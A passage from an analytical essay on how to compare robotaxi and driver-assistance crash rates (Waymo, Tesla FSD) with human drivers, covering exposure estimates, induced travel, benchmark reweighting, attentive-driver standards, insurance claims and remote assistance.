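The airbag comparison is good evidence that empty seats do not explain most of Waymo's advantage. If they did, injuries should have fallen much more than airbag deployments, but both reductions are 82%. The match is partly a coincidence, because the injury reduction is 74% without the underreporting adjustment. That is smaller than the airbag reduction, which strengthens Waymo's case.

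The reply depends on Waymo's statement about how its own airbags work, but we can test the result without it. Subtracting crashes in which the Waymo car's airbag fired leaves about 0.24 per million miles in which only another vehicle's did. The same subtraction for human drivers leaves about 0.55, so Waymo's rate is still less than half the human one.

The objection applies less to injuries to people outside the car. Waymo reports 24 injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists through June 2026, compared with about 201 expected from human drivers over the same distance. That is 88% fewer, or about 82% fewer without the underreporting adjustment. The older and much smaller IIHS data are less clear. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but there were only three such crashes, and the confidence interval for the ratio of the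 two rates runs from 0.38 to 3.69.

Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the claim. A claim about driving skill needs the correction, because empty seats can reduce injuries without any improvement in driving. For a claim about the total number of people hurt, Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer people at risk can reasonably count as a benefit. A taxi without a driver carries one fewer person who could be injured.

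### What to do when mileage is secret

When a company doesn't publish its mileage, researchers can look for figures it must give to state regulators, as Abdelhalim did, or settle for comparing the mix of crash types, as Jang did.

A third method, quasi-induced exposure, estimates how much a fleet drives from how often other drivers hit it. It assumes that a vehicle hit from behind contributed to the crash only by being there, so a fleet that drives twice as far should be hit about twice as often.

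Suppose a company's robotaxis run into the back of other vehicles 5 times, and other vehicles run into theirs 40 times. The striking-to-struck ratio is 5 ÷ 40 = 0.125. When two human drivers have a rear-end crash, one strikes and the other is struck, so the human ratio is 1. By this method, the robotaxis strike others about an eighth as often as human drivers do for the same amount of driving.

Jang applied the method to driverless crashes above a severity threshold and found a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, with a wider interval (0.00 to 0.45). These results give some evidence about companies that keep their mileage secret, but only for one kind of crash.

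Strikes are hard to count accurately. Contact data in the federal reports identified the robotaxi as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. A language model that read only the companies' narratives classified just 7 of them the same way. Jang therefore used the contact data for the main result.

The method fails if the way a robotaxi drives changes how often others hit it. A fleet might strike other vehicles as often per mile as human drivers do, but brake so abruptly that others rear-end it twice as often as they do human-driven cars. Its ratio would be 0.5, so it would appear to strike others half as often as human drivers, even though it was in more rear-end crashes overall.

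Jang looked for signs of this by checking how often the cars were stationary at impact. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the robotaxi was stationary 65% of the time and the human-driven vehicle 6%. In rear-end crashes, the robotaxi was stationary 52% of the time and the human-driven vehicle 65%, so robotaxis weren't unusually likely to be stationary. This is weak reassurance, because the figures cover only crashes that happened and can't show whether hard braking made crashes more common.

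Waymo's published mileage allows a better check. The 40% reduction in being rear-ended that Teoh and colleagues found is a rate ratio of 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 1.03). This ratio would be 1 if struck vehicles were a perfect stand-in for miles. Waymo's cars struck others twice and were struck 13 times, so quasi-induced exposure gives a ratio of 0.15. The true ratio per mile was 0.09, so the method probably made Waymo's cars look slightly worse than they were. The error could go the other way for another company's cars if they brake differently.

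Scanlon and colleagues think the method is probably unsuited to automated driving. The evidence for it comes from narrower technology, such as automatic emergency braking, where researchers assumed that a car's own brakes would not affect how often others hit it from behind. But a larger study using real mileage found that cars with the technology might be struck slightly less often. A system that does all the driving can affect every type of crash, so it is hard to find a type that depends only on distance driven. The objection is sound, and the IIHS figures support it, but a ratio as low as 0.121 would still be below 1 even if the struck count were several times too high.

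If companies published their mileage, researchers would not need a proxy for it. Scanlon and colleagues want companies to release the miles driven in each small area of the map, but not individual trips, which could reveal where people went. Teoh and colleagues want a national requirement to report miles by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

### Added traffic and deaths per resident

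A lower risk per mile reduces the number of deaths only if people don't drive enough extra miles to offset it. Scanlon and colleagues report that American road deaths fell from 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1976 to 1.20 in 2024, a drop of 64%. The number of deaths fell only 12%, from 44,525 to 39,345, because Americans drove about two and a half times as far.

Deaths per resident combine the danger of each mile with the number of miles people travel. In *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), the law professor told senators that a South Carolinian was ten times more likely to die in a crash than friends in the UK. Koopman prefers deaths per resident to deaths per mile. Zipper explains that robotaxis may do worse per resident because comfortable and eventually cheaper rides could encourage people to travel more or to leave trains and buses, which are very safe. Robotaxis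 also add empty miles. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than Uber's and Lyft's.

Waymo answers that its cars reduce crashes by more than 80%, so total driving would have to increase by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. This is an arithmetic mistake. If crashes per mile fall by 80%, each mile has a fifth of the original risk, so driving would have to increase fivefold, or by 400%, to produce the original number of crashes. In general, if *R* is the rate ratio, the extra driving that cancels the benefit is 1 ÷ *R* − 1.

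| Fewer crashes per mile | Rate ratio | Extra driving that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 68% | 0.32 | about 210% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 400% |
| 82% | 0.18 | about 460% |

Zipper gives a less favourable example and calculates it correctly. If automated cars are 20% safer and driving increases by 30%, crashes rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04.

Waymo's mistake makes its own case look weaker than it is, but the table also assumes that robotaxis have replaced all human driving. While both share the road, the effect on crashes also depends on how much human driving the robotaxis replace. A robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey adds a small crash risk without taking a human-driven car off the road. Crashes fall only if each robotaxi mile replaces more than *R* human-driven miles.

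Waymo's injury-crash ratio of 0.18 means that 100 robotaxi miles reduce total injury crashes only if they replace more than 18 human-driven miles. In California, about 54 of those 100 miles have a passenger aboard. If the trips replaced are private-car trips of the same length, about a third of the passenger miles must come from people who would otherwise have gone by car. Without the underreporting adjustment, the share is about half. The requirement is lower if Waymo replaces human ride-hailing, because that also removes the miles human drivers cover without a passenger. These estimates assume that the extra traffic doesn't change the crash risk of everyone else on the road.

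Waymo also cites studies in which shared automated vehicles greatly reduce total driving. That reduction depends on strangers sharing rides. Abdelhalim found that the number of passengers per trip in California stayed at about 1.4, which suggests that few strangers share rides. The public part of the California reports doesn't record how riders would otherwise have travelled, so it can't show whether Waymo has reduced injury crashes per resident. For deaths alone, even the ratio per mile is still too uncertain to use in this calculation.

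## Did people and machines drive in the same conditions?

People crash more often per mile on city streets than on highways, and more often late at night than at midday. Dividing crashes by miles doesn't account for these differences, so a machine that does most of its driving in places and at times when crashes are rare will have a low crash rate even if it drives no better than a person.

### A worse driver with a better record

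Suppose people crash 1.0 times per million miles on highways and 4.0 times in cities, and do half their driving in each. A machine crashes 20% more often than people on both kinds of road, but does 95% of its driving on highways.

| | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million highway miles | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Crashes per million city miles | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Share of miles on highways | 50% | 95% |
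| Crashes per million miles overall | 2.5 | 1.38 |

The machine's overall rate is 0.95 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 4.8 = 1.38. Dividing by the overall human rate of 2.5 gives a rate ratio of 0.55, so the machine appears 45% safer although it is worse on every road. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The remedy is to calculate how often people would crash if they also did 95% of their driving on highways, which is 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 4.0 = 1.15 crashes per million miles. The machine's crash rate is 1.2 times that benchmark, which is the true ratio.

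### Tesla's driver-assistance claims

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary, so its crash record reflects the performance of both the system and the driver. A letter from two US senators to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), lists some of the company's claims. Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, showed a chart that included the claim "85% less crashes".

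In February 2026 Tesla updated its North American figures, which cover twelve months and all types of road. With FSD engaged, its cars drove 5.30 million miles per major collision (Teslarati, 2026). Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the figures for older Teslas and for the whole country.

| Comparison group | Miles per major collision | Apparent reduction with FSD |
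|---|---|---|
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 | 88% |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 84% |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.18 million | 59% |

When a person does all the driving, Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking and lane-departure correction go 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the supposed average American vehicle. FSD's eightfold advantage over the US average is that 3.3-fold difference, which has nothing to do with FSD, multiplied by a 2.4-fold difference that might be due to it.

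Part of the 3.3 comes from defining a crash differently for the two groups. For its own cars, Tesla counts a major collision when an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset goes off. For the US average, it counts all vehicles in crashes from which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Many crashes lead to a tow but don't set off an airbag, so the national rate looks too high. Tesla chose this federal database as the closest match in severity, but the senators point out that federal data have a separate category for airbag deployments. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that Tesla's statistics are inflated by a factor of three overall.

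Vehicle age also affects the comparison. The average vehicle on North American roads is 12.6 years old, and many vehicles that old lack automatic emergency braking. Comparing FSD with them credits FSD for features that a new car has anyway. Tesla's comparison with its own cars without active safety features has the same problem, because those cars are mostly early models.

Tesla also publishes separate US averages for highways and for other roads. It has no matching federal figures, so it splits the national rate in the proportions it finds among its own manually driven cars. The two averages therefore can't show how risk differs by road type for other American drivers.

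### What happens when road type is held constant

The fairest of the three comparisons is with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, and Tesla has published enough data to adjust this comparison for road type. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies prepared for European regulators, lists miles driven and major collisions on four types of road in North America for January to October 2025.

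| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual, major collisions per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% fewer |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% fewer |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% fewer |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% fewer |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 61% fewer |

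Drivers use FSD disproportionately on highways, where manual driving is safest. If people had driven manually on FSD's mix of roads, at the manual collision rate for each class of road, they would have had 0.39 major collisions per million miles instead of 0.51. This comparison lowers FSD's reduction in major collisions from 61% to 49%.

Unlike the invented machine, FSD has a lower rate on every class of road, so road type doesn't explain its whole advantage. But the adjustment covers only road type, and Tesla acknowledges that it can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that the results are "not causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Drivers also decide when to use FSD. If they turn it off for a snowstorm or a confusing construction zone, those miles and any crashes count as manual driving.

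Driving conditions could explain the remaining 49% only if manual miles were about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same class of road. That is a large difference, but drivers could produce a good part of it by choosing when to use FSD.

The senators also object to two of Tesla's counting rules. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD in a bad position and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. If the true ratio were 1 and this rule alone explained the difference, the rule would have excluded about 370 major collisions from FSD's count, nearly as many as the 382 that Tesla included.

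The other objection is that Tesla's cars report their own collisions, so a crash that destroys the car's communications may never enter the data. This is a serious flaw in the comparison with the US average, which is based on police-reported crashes. It matters less when comparing FSD with manual driving, because Tesla could miss crashes in both groups.

Tesla's breakdown doesn't separate drivers by age either. Crash rates vary with age, so if the people who use FSD are older or younger than other Tesla drivers, age could explain part of the difference.

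Tesla has since made a similar claim for Europe, saying that FSD had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving over 65 million km (about 40 million miles) in five EU countries (Thai, 2026). At FSD's North American rate, only about eight major collisions would be expected over that distance, so chance could change the ratio substantially even if FSD and human drivers had used identical roads.

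### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Mismatched conditions and definitions can also make a machine look worse than it is. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the service's cars had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or once every 57,000 miles. Tesla's safety report gives one minor collision per 229,000 miles for the average driver, which makes the robotaxis look four times as dangerous.

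The 14 crashes and the minor collisions were counted by different rules. Tesla records a minor collision only if the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, but companies must report many gentler bumps to NHTSA. The 229,000-mile figure also includes highway driving across the country, while the robotaxis drove in one city.

The IIHS study kept 22% of reported robotaxi crashes as possibly police-reportable. As a rough correction, if that share held for Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would qualify, or 3.9 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in Austin at 3.48 in 2024. With only three crashes, Tesla's true rate could be from about 0.8 to 11, so the record to January 2026 doesn't show whether its robotaxis were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

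Tesla's robotaxis had about 17.5 reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's had 7.4 up to the end of 2024, even though the rules then required companies to report more trivial crashes. The gap is a reason for concern about Tesla's robotaxis, but it doesn't measure the difference in safety because the fleets drove in different places.

### Reweighting the human benchmark

Waymo's cars go where customers want to go, so they drive more in commercial districts and less in quiet residential ones than a city's residents do. A citywide average is therefore the wrong benchmark for them.

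Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, set out the correction that Waymo now applies. All five researchers worked for the company. They divided three counties into cells of roughly 1.3 square kilometres and calculated a human crash rate for each cell from 2022 police and traffic data. Then they averaged those rates, giving each cell a weight equal to the miles Waymo drove there:

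reweighted benchmark = sum over all areas of (machine's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area) ÷ machine's total miles

This is the same calculation that turned 2.5 into 1.15 in the invented example, with cells in place of road types. It estimates how often people would have crashed if they had spread their driving across the cells as the machine did.

The study used 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024. Reweighting raised the human benchmark for injury crashes by 38% in San Francisco, 19% in Phoenix and 34% in Los Angeles. It raised the benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or worse by 47% in San Francisco and 20% in Phoenix, but there was no clear change in Los Angeles.

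All the large adjustments favoured Waymo, which invites suspicion, but reweighting can also work against the company. Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with fewer crashes than the rest of the city. Reweighting lowered the benchmark in those early months, so a citywide average would have made Waymo look safer by comparison. Reweighting barely changed the benchmark in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, where an earlier fleet operated. Waymo publishes its miles and the human crash counts for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

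Time of day needs the same adjustment, but traffic counts are usually yearly averages. Chen and colleagues could adjust for it only in San Francisco, using 2016 traffic estimates. Waymo did 40.5% of its driving there between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for people. Matching Waymo's hours raised the human benchmark by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for crashes with an airbag deployment. The benchmark for fatal crashes fell by 2%, well within the margin of error.

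A later study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, had better data. It combined county crash records with detailed traffic volumes from the data company Inrix. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends. The study found that human crash rates would be 1.41 to 1.71 times their actual level if people drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo.

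Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than that adjusted benchmark over 127 million miles (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%). Without the adjustment, the rate ratio would rise from 0.18 to between 0.25 and 0.31, which is still 69% to 75% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo's public website adjusts its comparison with human drivers for location but not for time of day. Waymo's cars drive more at dangerous hours, so the crash reductions it publishes are probably slightly too small.

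### Why two San Francisco benchmarks differ fivefold

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS study uses 1.27. In other cities the two rates are much closer, especially after removing Waymo's adjustment for crashes not reported to police.

| City | Waymo's injury benchmark | Without the underreporting adjustment | IIHS human rate |
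|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The near-perfect agreement in Phoenix and Los Angeles is partly luck, because Waymo reweights its benchmark and IIHS does not. Still, the agreement suggests that the fivefold gap in San Francisco has local causes.

The underreporting adjustment multiplies Waymo's benchmark by 1.47. Reweighting multiplies it by roughly another 1.38, if the June 2024 figure still holds now that Waymo has driven 82 million miles in the Bay Area. Without both adjustments, the benchmark would be about 3.3.

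The choice of years explains a little more. Waymo's benchmark files still had 2022 in their names in September 2025, while the IIHS figure covers 2022 to 2024. The IIHS rate was 1.39 in 2022 and 2023 and 1.09 in 2024. Human drivers had about as many injury crashes in 2024 as the year before, but the official mileage rose by 29%. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the mileage data or a change in how the state reports it. Using 2022 alone would raise the IIHS rate by about 9%.

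A factor of about 2.4 remains, and the most likely cause is the difference in geographic boundaries. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urbanised area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's cars at the time stayed roughly within San Francisco County, the dense city itself. The police records for 2022 give a partial check, because neither source reweighted them or adjusted them for underreporting. Chen and colleagues found 5.86 police-reported crash involvements per million miles in the county, 2.3 times the 2.55 that Teoh and colleagues found in the wider area.

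The boundary may not be the only cause. Many Californian crash records lacked coordinates, so the IIHS researchers matched places by name as best they could. When a record didn't give the road type, they used the road's name to judge whether it was a freeway. They also included all vehicles, while Waymo's researchers included only passenger vehicles, though these make up over 90% of urban miles. The published data aren't enough to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the boundary.

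Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Its estimated reduction depends on which human rate it faces:

| Human rate for San Francisco | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark | 6.71 | 90% |
| Without the underreporting adjustment | 4.56 | 85% |
| Also without reweighting | about 3.3 | about 80% |
| IIHS, wider area, 2022 only | 1.39 | 52% |
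| IIHS, wider area, 2022 to 2024 | 1.27 | 47% |

The comparison in the last two rows is unfair to Waymo. Its rate of 0.67 includes every reported injury, even when a person complained of pain and walked away, while the IIHS human rate includes only crashes reported to police. IIHS applied a similar standard to Waymo and counted five injury crashes in 16 million miles, or 0.31 per million. That is about 75% lower than the human rate, but with only five crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 92%.

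The county is the better boundary for cars that stayed in the city, so the true reduction there is more likely to lie between 80% and 90% than near 50%. As the service spreads into the suburbs, the wider area becomes a more reasonable match, and the benchmark should fall.

San Francisco also has a large influence on Waymo's national result. It accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes estimated for human drivers, about 553 of 1,024. Replacing San Francisco's benchmark with the IIHS rate, raised for underreporting in the same way, would reduce Waymo's overall advantage from 82% to 71%. Also removing the underreporting adjustment in every city would reduce it to 57%. This last comparison is deliberately harsh because it counts Waymo's minor injuries in full but ignores unreported human crashes and the extra danger of San Francisco's streets.

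### Weather, speed limits and newer cars

Reweighting can correct for a condition only if someone has measured how much people drive in it, and nobody has done that for severe weather. Waymo's cars don't operate in the heaviest fog, rain or blowing sand, while people sometimes do, and the crashes they have then stay in the benchmark. This favours Waymo, but probably not by much. Only 4.9% of human crash involvements in the IIHS data happened on wet roads, so removing them all would lower the human rate by at most 4.9%.

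Speed limits differ far more. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's happened where the limit was above 45 mph, compared with 20% of human drivers'. The human records lack the speed limit for almost a quarter of crashes, and without mileage for each type of road, these shares don't measure risk. But they show that the two groups drove on different streets, and a crash at 25 mph is less likely to kill someone than one at 50. Waymo's reweighting partly corrects for this, because slow downtown streets and fast suburban roads mostly fall in different cells, but it doesn't distinguish a busy main road from a side street in the same cell.

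The size of Waymo's advantage makes it less likely that factors like these explain all of it. With a rate ratio of 0.18, Waymo's conditions would have to be more than five times as safe as the benchmark's to explain the whole difference. Place and time together changed the benchmark by a factor of 1.7 at most, and in the opposite direction. A much smaller difference in conditions could fully explain a 20% reduction in crashes.

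The crash comparison also doesn't adjust for vehicle age. Waymo's fleet is newer than the average car, and newer cars brake for obstacles and protect their occupants better. Insurance claims suggest vehicle age makes only a small difference. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

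No adjustment can supply data for conditions that neither side drove in. Waymo's results come from cities with almost no snow, so they don't show how its cars would compare with people on an icy road in Minneapolis.

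## Which human drivers are the comparison, and does the machine drive alone?

Even on the same streets at the same hours, human drivers differ widely. Some are drunk, tired, texting or newly licensed, and many drive old cars without automatic braking. The Waymo and IIHS benchmarks include crashes by all of these drivers. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, points out that a machine as safe as the average driver has a crash rate between those of drunk and sober drivers.

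Researchers can choose a stricter comparison, but it answers a different question.

| Human comparator | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All current drivers | Would replacing today's driving reduce harm? |
| An attentive, unimpaired driver | Does the machine drive as well as people do when they follow the rules and pay attention? |
| A professional driver | Does it match the people who do this job for pay? |
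| A driver of a recent car | Is it safer than a person with modern safety equipment? |

### How often does an attentive driver crash?

Calculating a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers requires both the number of crashes they have and the number of miles they drive. Police often record whether a driver who crashed had been drinking, but nobody records the miles that people drive drunk without crashing. Distraction and fatigue are even harder to account for, because police don't record them reliably even when there is a crash.

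Goodall avoids this problem by using a naturalistic driving study, in which researchers put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and record their ordinary driving. The largest such study, SHRP 2, followed more than 3,500 American drivers for three years and 30 million miles. Analysts noted what drivers were doing in 905 crashes and in 19,732 short samples of driving without a crash. The samples can substitute for the missing miles because if drivers are distracted in half of the samples, they are probably distracted for about half of their driving.

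Distracted drivers had 68.3% of the crashes but made up 51.93% of the samples, so they crashed at 0.683 ÷ 0.5193 = 1.32 times the average rate. An earlier analysis of the same study had found that they crash twice as often as "model" drivers, who are sober, rested, attentive and cautious, so the model driver's rate is 1.32 ÷ 2 = 0.66 of the average. The average was 20.2 crashes per million miles, and Goodall, after some rounding, puts the model driver's rate at 13.5, which is 33% below the average.

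Almost all of the difference comes from excluding distracted driving, which alone lowers the rate from 20.2 to 13.5. Excluding only drunk driving lowers it to 20.1. Alcohol has so little effect partly because the study counts even low-speed bumps that do no damage, so its crash rate is more than nine times the police-reported rate. Goodall applies the same 33% reduction to injuries and deaths, but alcohol probably plays a much larger part in those, so a sober driver's advantage there may be greater.

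The 33% may also be partly due to confounding. In the same data, people with a child in the back seat crashed half as often as the model driver. Part of that gap probably comes from who drives children, and where and when they drive. Attentive and distracted miles could differ in similar ways.

Waymo's researchers also object that drivers who give up one distraction often take up another. They cite a study in which people who weren't using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting. This is a good reason not to expect a phone ban to eliminate distracted driving, but a weaker objection to the benchmark, which only has to describe how often attentive people crash.

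If the 33% did hold for injury crashes, the stricter standard would shrink Waymo's advantage from 82% to 73%, or from 74% to 61% without the underreporting adjustment. Attentive drivers would have to crash at least 74% less often than average to match Waymo, and nothing in Goodall's data suggests that they do.

### Simulating an attentive driver

A simulation avoids the problem of missing miles by putting the machine and a model of a human driver into the same emergencies. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and two colleagues, all of whom worked for Waymo, reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's sudden, unexpected move, first with Waymo's system and then with a human-driver model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict").

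The model simulates a driver who never drinks, tires or looks away, and the researchers acknowledge that no real person drives so consistently. The simulated driver's reaction time depends on how the conflict develops, because people respond faster to some dangers than to others. A second model then determines how the driver brakes and steers.

In 16 conflicts, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. Waymo's system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%, so Waymo's system left less than half as much risk. A difference of two collisions in 16 is weak evidence of superiority. The sample also includes only crashes that people had, so it leaves out situations that people handle easily but software might not.

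NIEON also starts each conflict with the speed and position that Waymo's system had chosen. The comparison isolates skill in an emergency, but it can't show whether a careful person would have avoided the emergency.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows why that matters. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car braked but still hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near an elementary school. The child had minor injuries. According to *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay in the automated-driving newsletter Changing Lanes, Waymo argued that the incident showed its system's safety benefit, and supporters said a person would have hit the child at a higher speed.

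The essay contrasts this with Koopman's standard of a "careful and competent" driver. It was drop-off time, with double-parked cars, a crossing guard and children on the pavements. A careful driver would have slowed down before any child ran out. If the Waymo car was going too fast for the scene, a simulated driver starting at the same speed would have been going too fast as well.

### The case for the average driver

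The average driver is the right comparison for measuring the machine's effect on present harm. Drunk and distracted drivers hurt people now, and a machine that replaces them prevents injuries, even if an exemplary driver would have avoided them too. Scanlon and colleagues call this a "status quo" question and note that researchers have traditionally judged safety technology this way. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, measure its effect against all current driving.

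Comparing the machine with the average human driver assumes that it replaces average driving. A robotaxi that takes somebody home from a bar may replace a drunk driver, in which case the comparison understates the benefit. If the passenger would otherwise have called an Uber, the robotaxi replaces a driver who is probably sober, and the comparison may overstate the benefit.

Critics of using the average driver as the benchmark are asking how a machine ought to drive. Goodall considers it irresponsible to introduce a machine that crashes as often as a person who sometimes breaks the law. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of simulated drivers, likewise rules out less skilled and less experienced drivers as references. Robotaxis also carry paying passengers, and people already expect more of bus and taxi drivers than of ordinary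 motorists.

The stricter standard can delay a machine that is safer than average, which leaves more of the driving to people who may be drunk or exhausted. Changing Lanes takes this objection seriously but replies that the same argument would justify any system that beats the average, however badly it behaved around children. The essay proposes specific requirements for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones and construction sites. That seems sensible, because a good average can hide dangerous behaviour in one kind of place, and a rule for school zones can be set without estimating how often a careful driver crashes.

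Such an estimate would be hard to get from professional drivers. Goodall considers buses the best comparison among other forms of transport, since their drivers have special training and licences. But American buses have 4.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 2.1 for passenger cars, and they injure people outside the vehicle nearly twice as often per mile, although they crash 22% less often per hour. Buses average only 11 mph and work mostly in dense cities, so these figures are a poor measure of how well their drivers drive.

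The work of ride-hailing drivers is much closer to a robotaxi's. With support from General Motors and Cruise, the University of Michigan built a benchmark from their driving in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. RCR Wireless reports that it covered the whole city except some roads with speed limits above 35 mph. The benchmark matches a robotaxi's streets and job, but it includes whatever distraction and fatigue those drivers had, so it isn't a benchmark for careful driving.

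Many people would prefer to compare the machine with themselves. In a survey of 504 people that Goodall reviews, 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver, and most wanted an automated vehicle to be safer than at least 95% of drivers. That preference is hard to turn into a benchmark. The SHRP 2 study recorded only 1,148 crashes among 3,546 participants, so a large share had none, and a fleet held to the standard of the top 1% might never be allowed to crash, however far it drove.

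### Insurance claims and newer cars

*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, compares Waymo with people driving newer cars. The study, a collaboration between Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covers 25.3 million driverless miles. It uses third-party liability claims, in which other people seek payment for damage or injury.

| Human comparator | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
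|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

In the two rows, Waymo has 8% as many injury claims per mile as all drivers and 10% as many as drivers of newer cars. Drivers of newer cars therefore have about 20% fewer claims per mile than all drivers (8 ÷ 10 = 80%). Because the published percentages are rounded, the true reduction could be anywhere from 11% to 29%. Some of it may come from the people who buy new cars rather than from the cars themselves.

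Claims are more independent than the crash counts because they start with people outside the company, though the mileage still comes from Waymo.

Liability claims depend on responsibility as well as harm. If another driver runs a red light and injures a Waymo passenger, the claim would normally go to that driver's insurer. If a robotaxi brakes abruptly and a car hits it from behind, the other driver will often be liable even if the braking contributed to the crash. Claims are therefore suited to measuring how often the machine is at fault, but they can't show how many people were hurt.

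They also depend on people's willingness to claim. Somebody might claim against a large company more readily than against a neighbour, or might drop a weak claim on learning that the car had filmed the crash. These effects work in opposite directions, and the percentages don't show which is larger.

Waymo (2024) overstated the results when it said the study provides "robust evidence" that the company wasn't responsible for the vast majority of its collisions. The study compares claims per mile, but finding the share of collisions for which Waymo was responsible would require dividing its claims by its collisions. A fleet with 90% fewer claims and 90% fewer collisions than human drivers would be responsible for the same share of its collisions as they are.

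Four of the study's six authors worked for Waymo, so the company being judged helped choose the benchmark and the method. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and the gap is too large for a small bias to explain. But insurance records are generally private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis as easily as one that uses public crash data.

### When people help the machine

The machine's side of the comparison may include human drivers too. If a safety driver takes over in time to prevent a crash, no crash is recorded. Goodall cites 159,840 unplanned takeovers in 3.67 million miles of testing in California between 2014 and 2018, or one every 23 miles. Most probably didn't prevent a crash, but if even a small share did, it would affect the comparison. The recorded crash rate measures the software and a trained driver together, so it doesn't show how the software would do alone or with a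 tired owner at the wheel. Tesla's figures for supervised driving have the same limitation.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) describe Waymo's driverless service as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely", but the cars can request remote assistance. Under the engineering standard's definition, quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), remote assistance means that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice so that it can continue a trip when it meets a situation it can't manage. In remote driving, by contrast, the person controls the vehicle and must monitor it continuously (*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, 2026).

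Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, argues that safety claims should account for this help. Zipper quotes her as writing that a company must include "information on the nature of human babysitting". She also suggested that remote staff may have played a part in the stoppages of 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights and many Waymo cars got stuck at junctions.

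Waymo replied that TÜV SÜD, a German safety-certification company, had audited its remote assistance and found that it followed industry best practice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that remote staff don't monitor cars continuously. A car sends them a question and can reject their answer. About 70 staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drive over four million miles a week.

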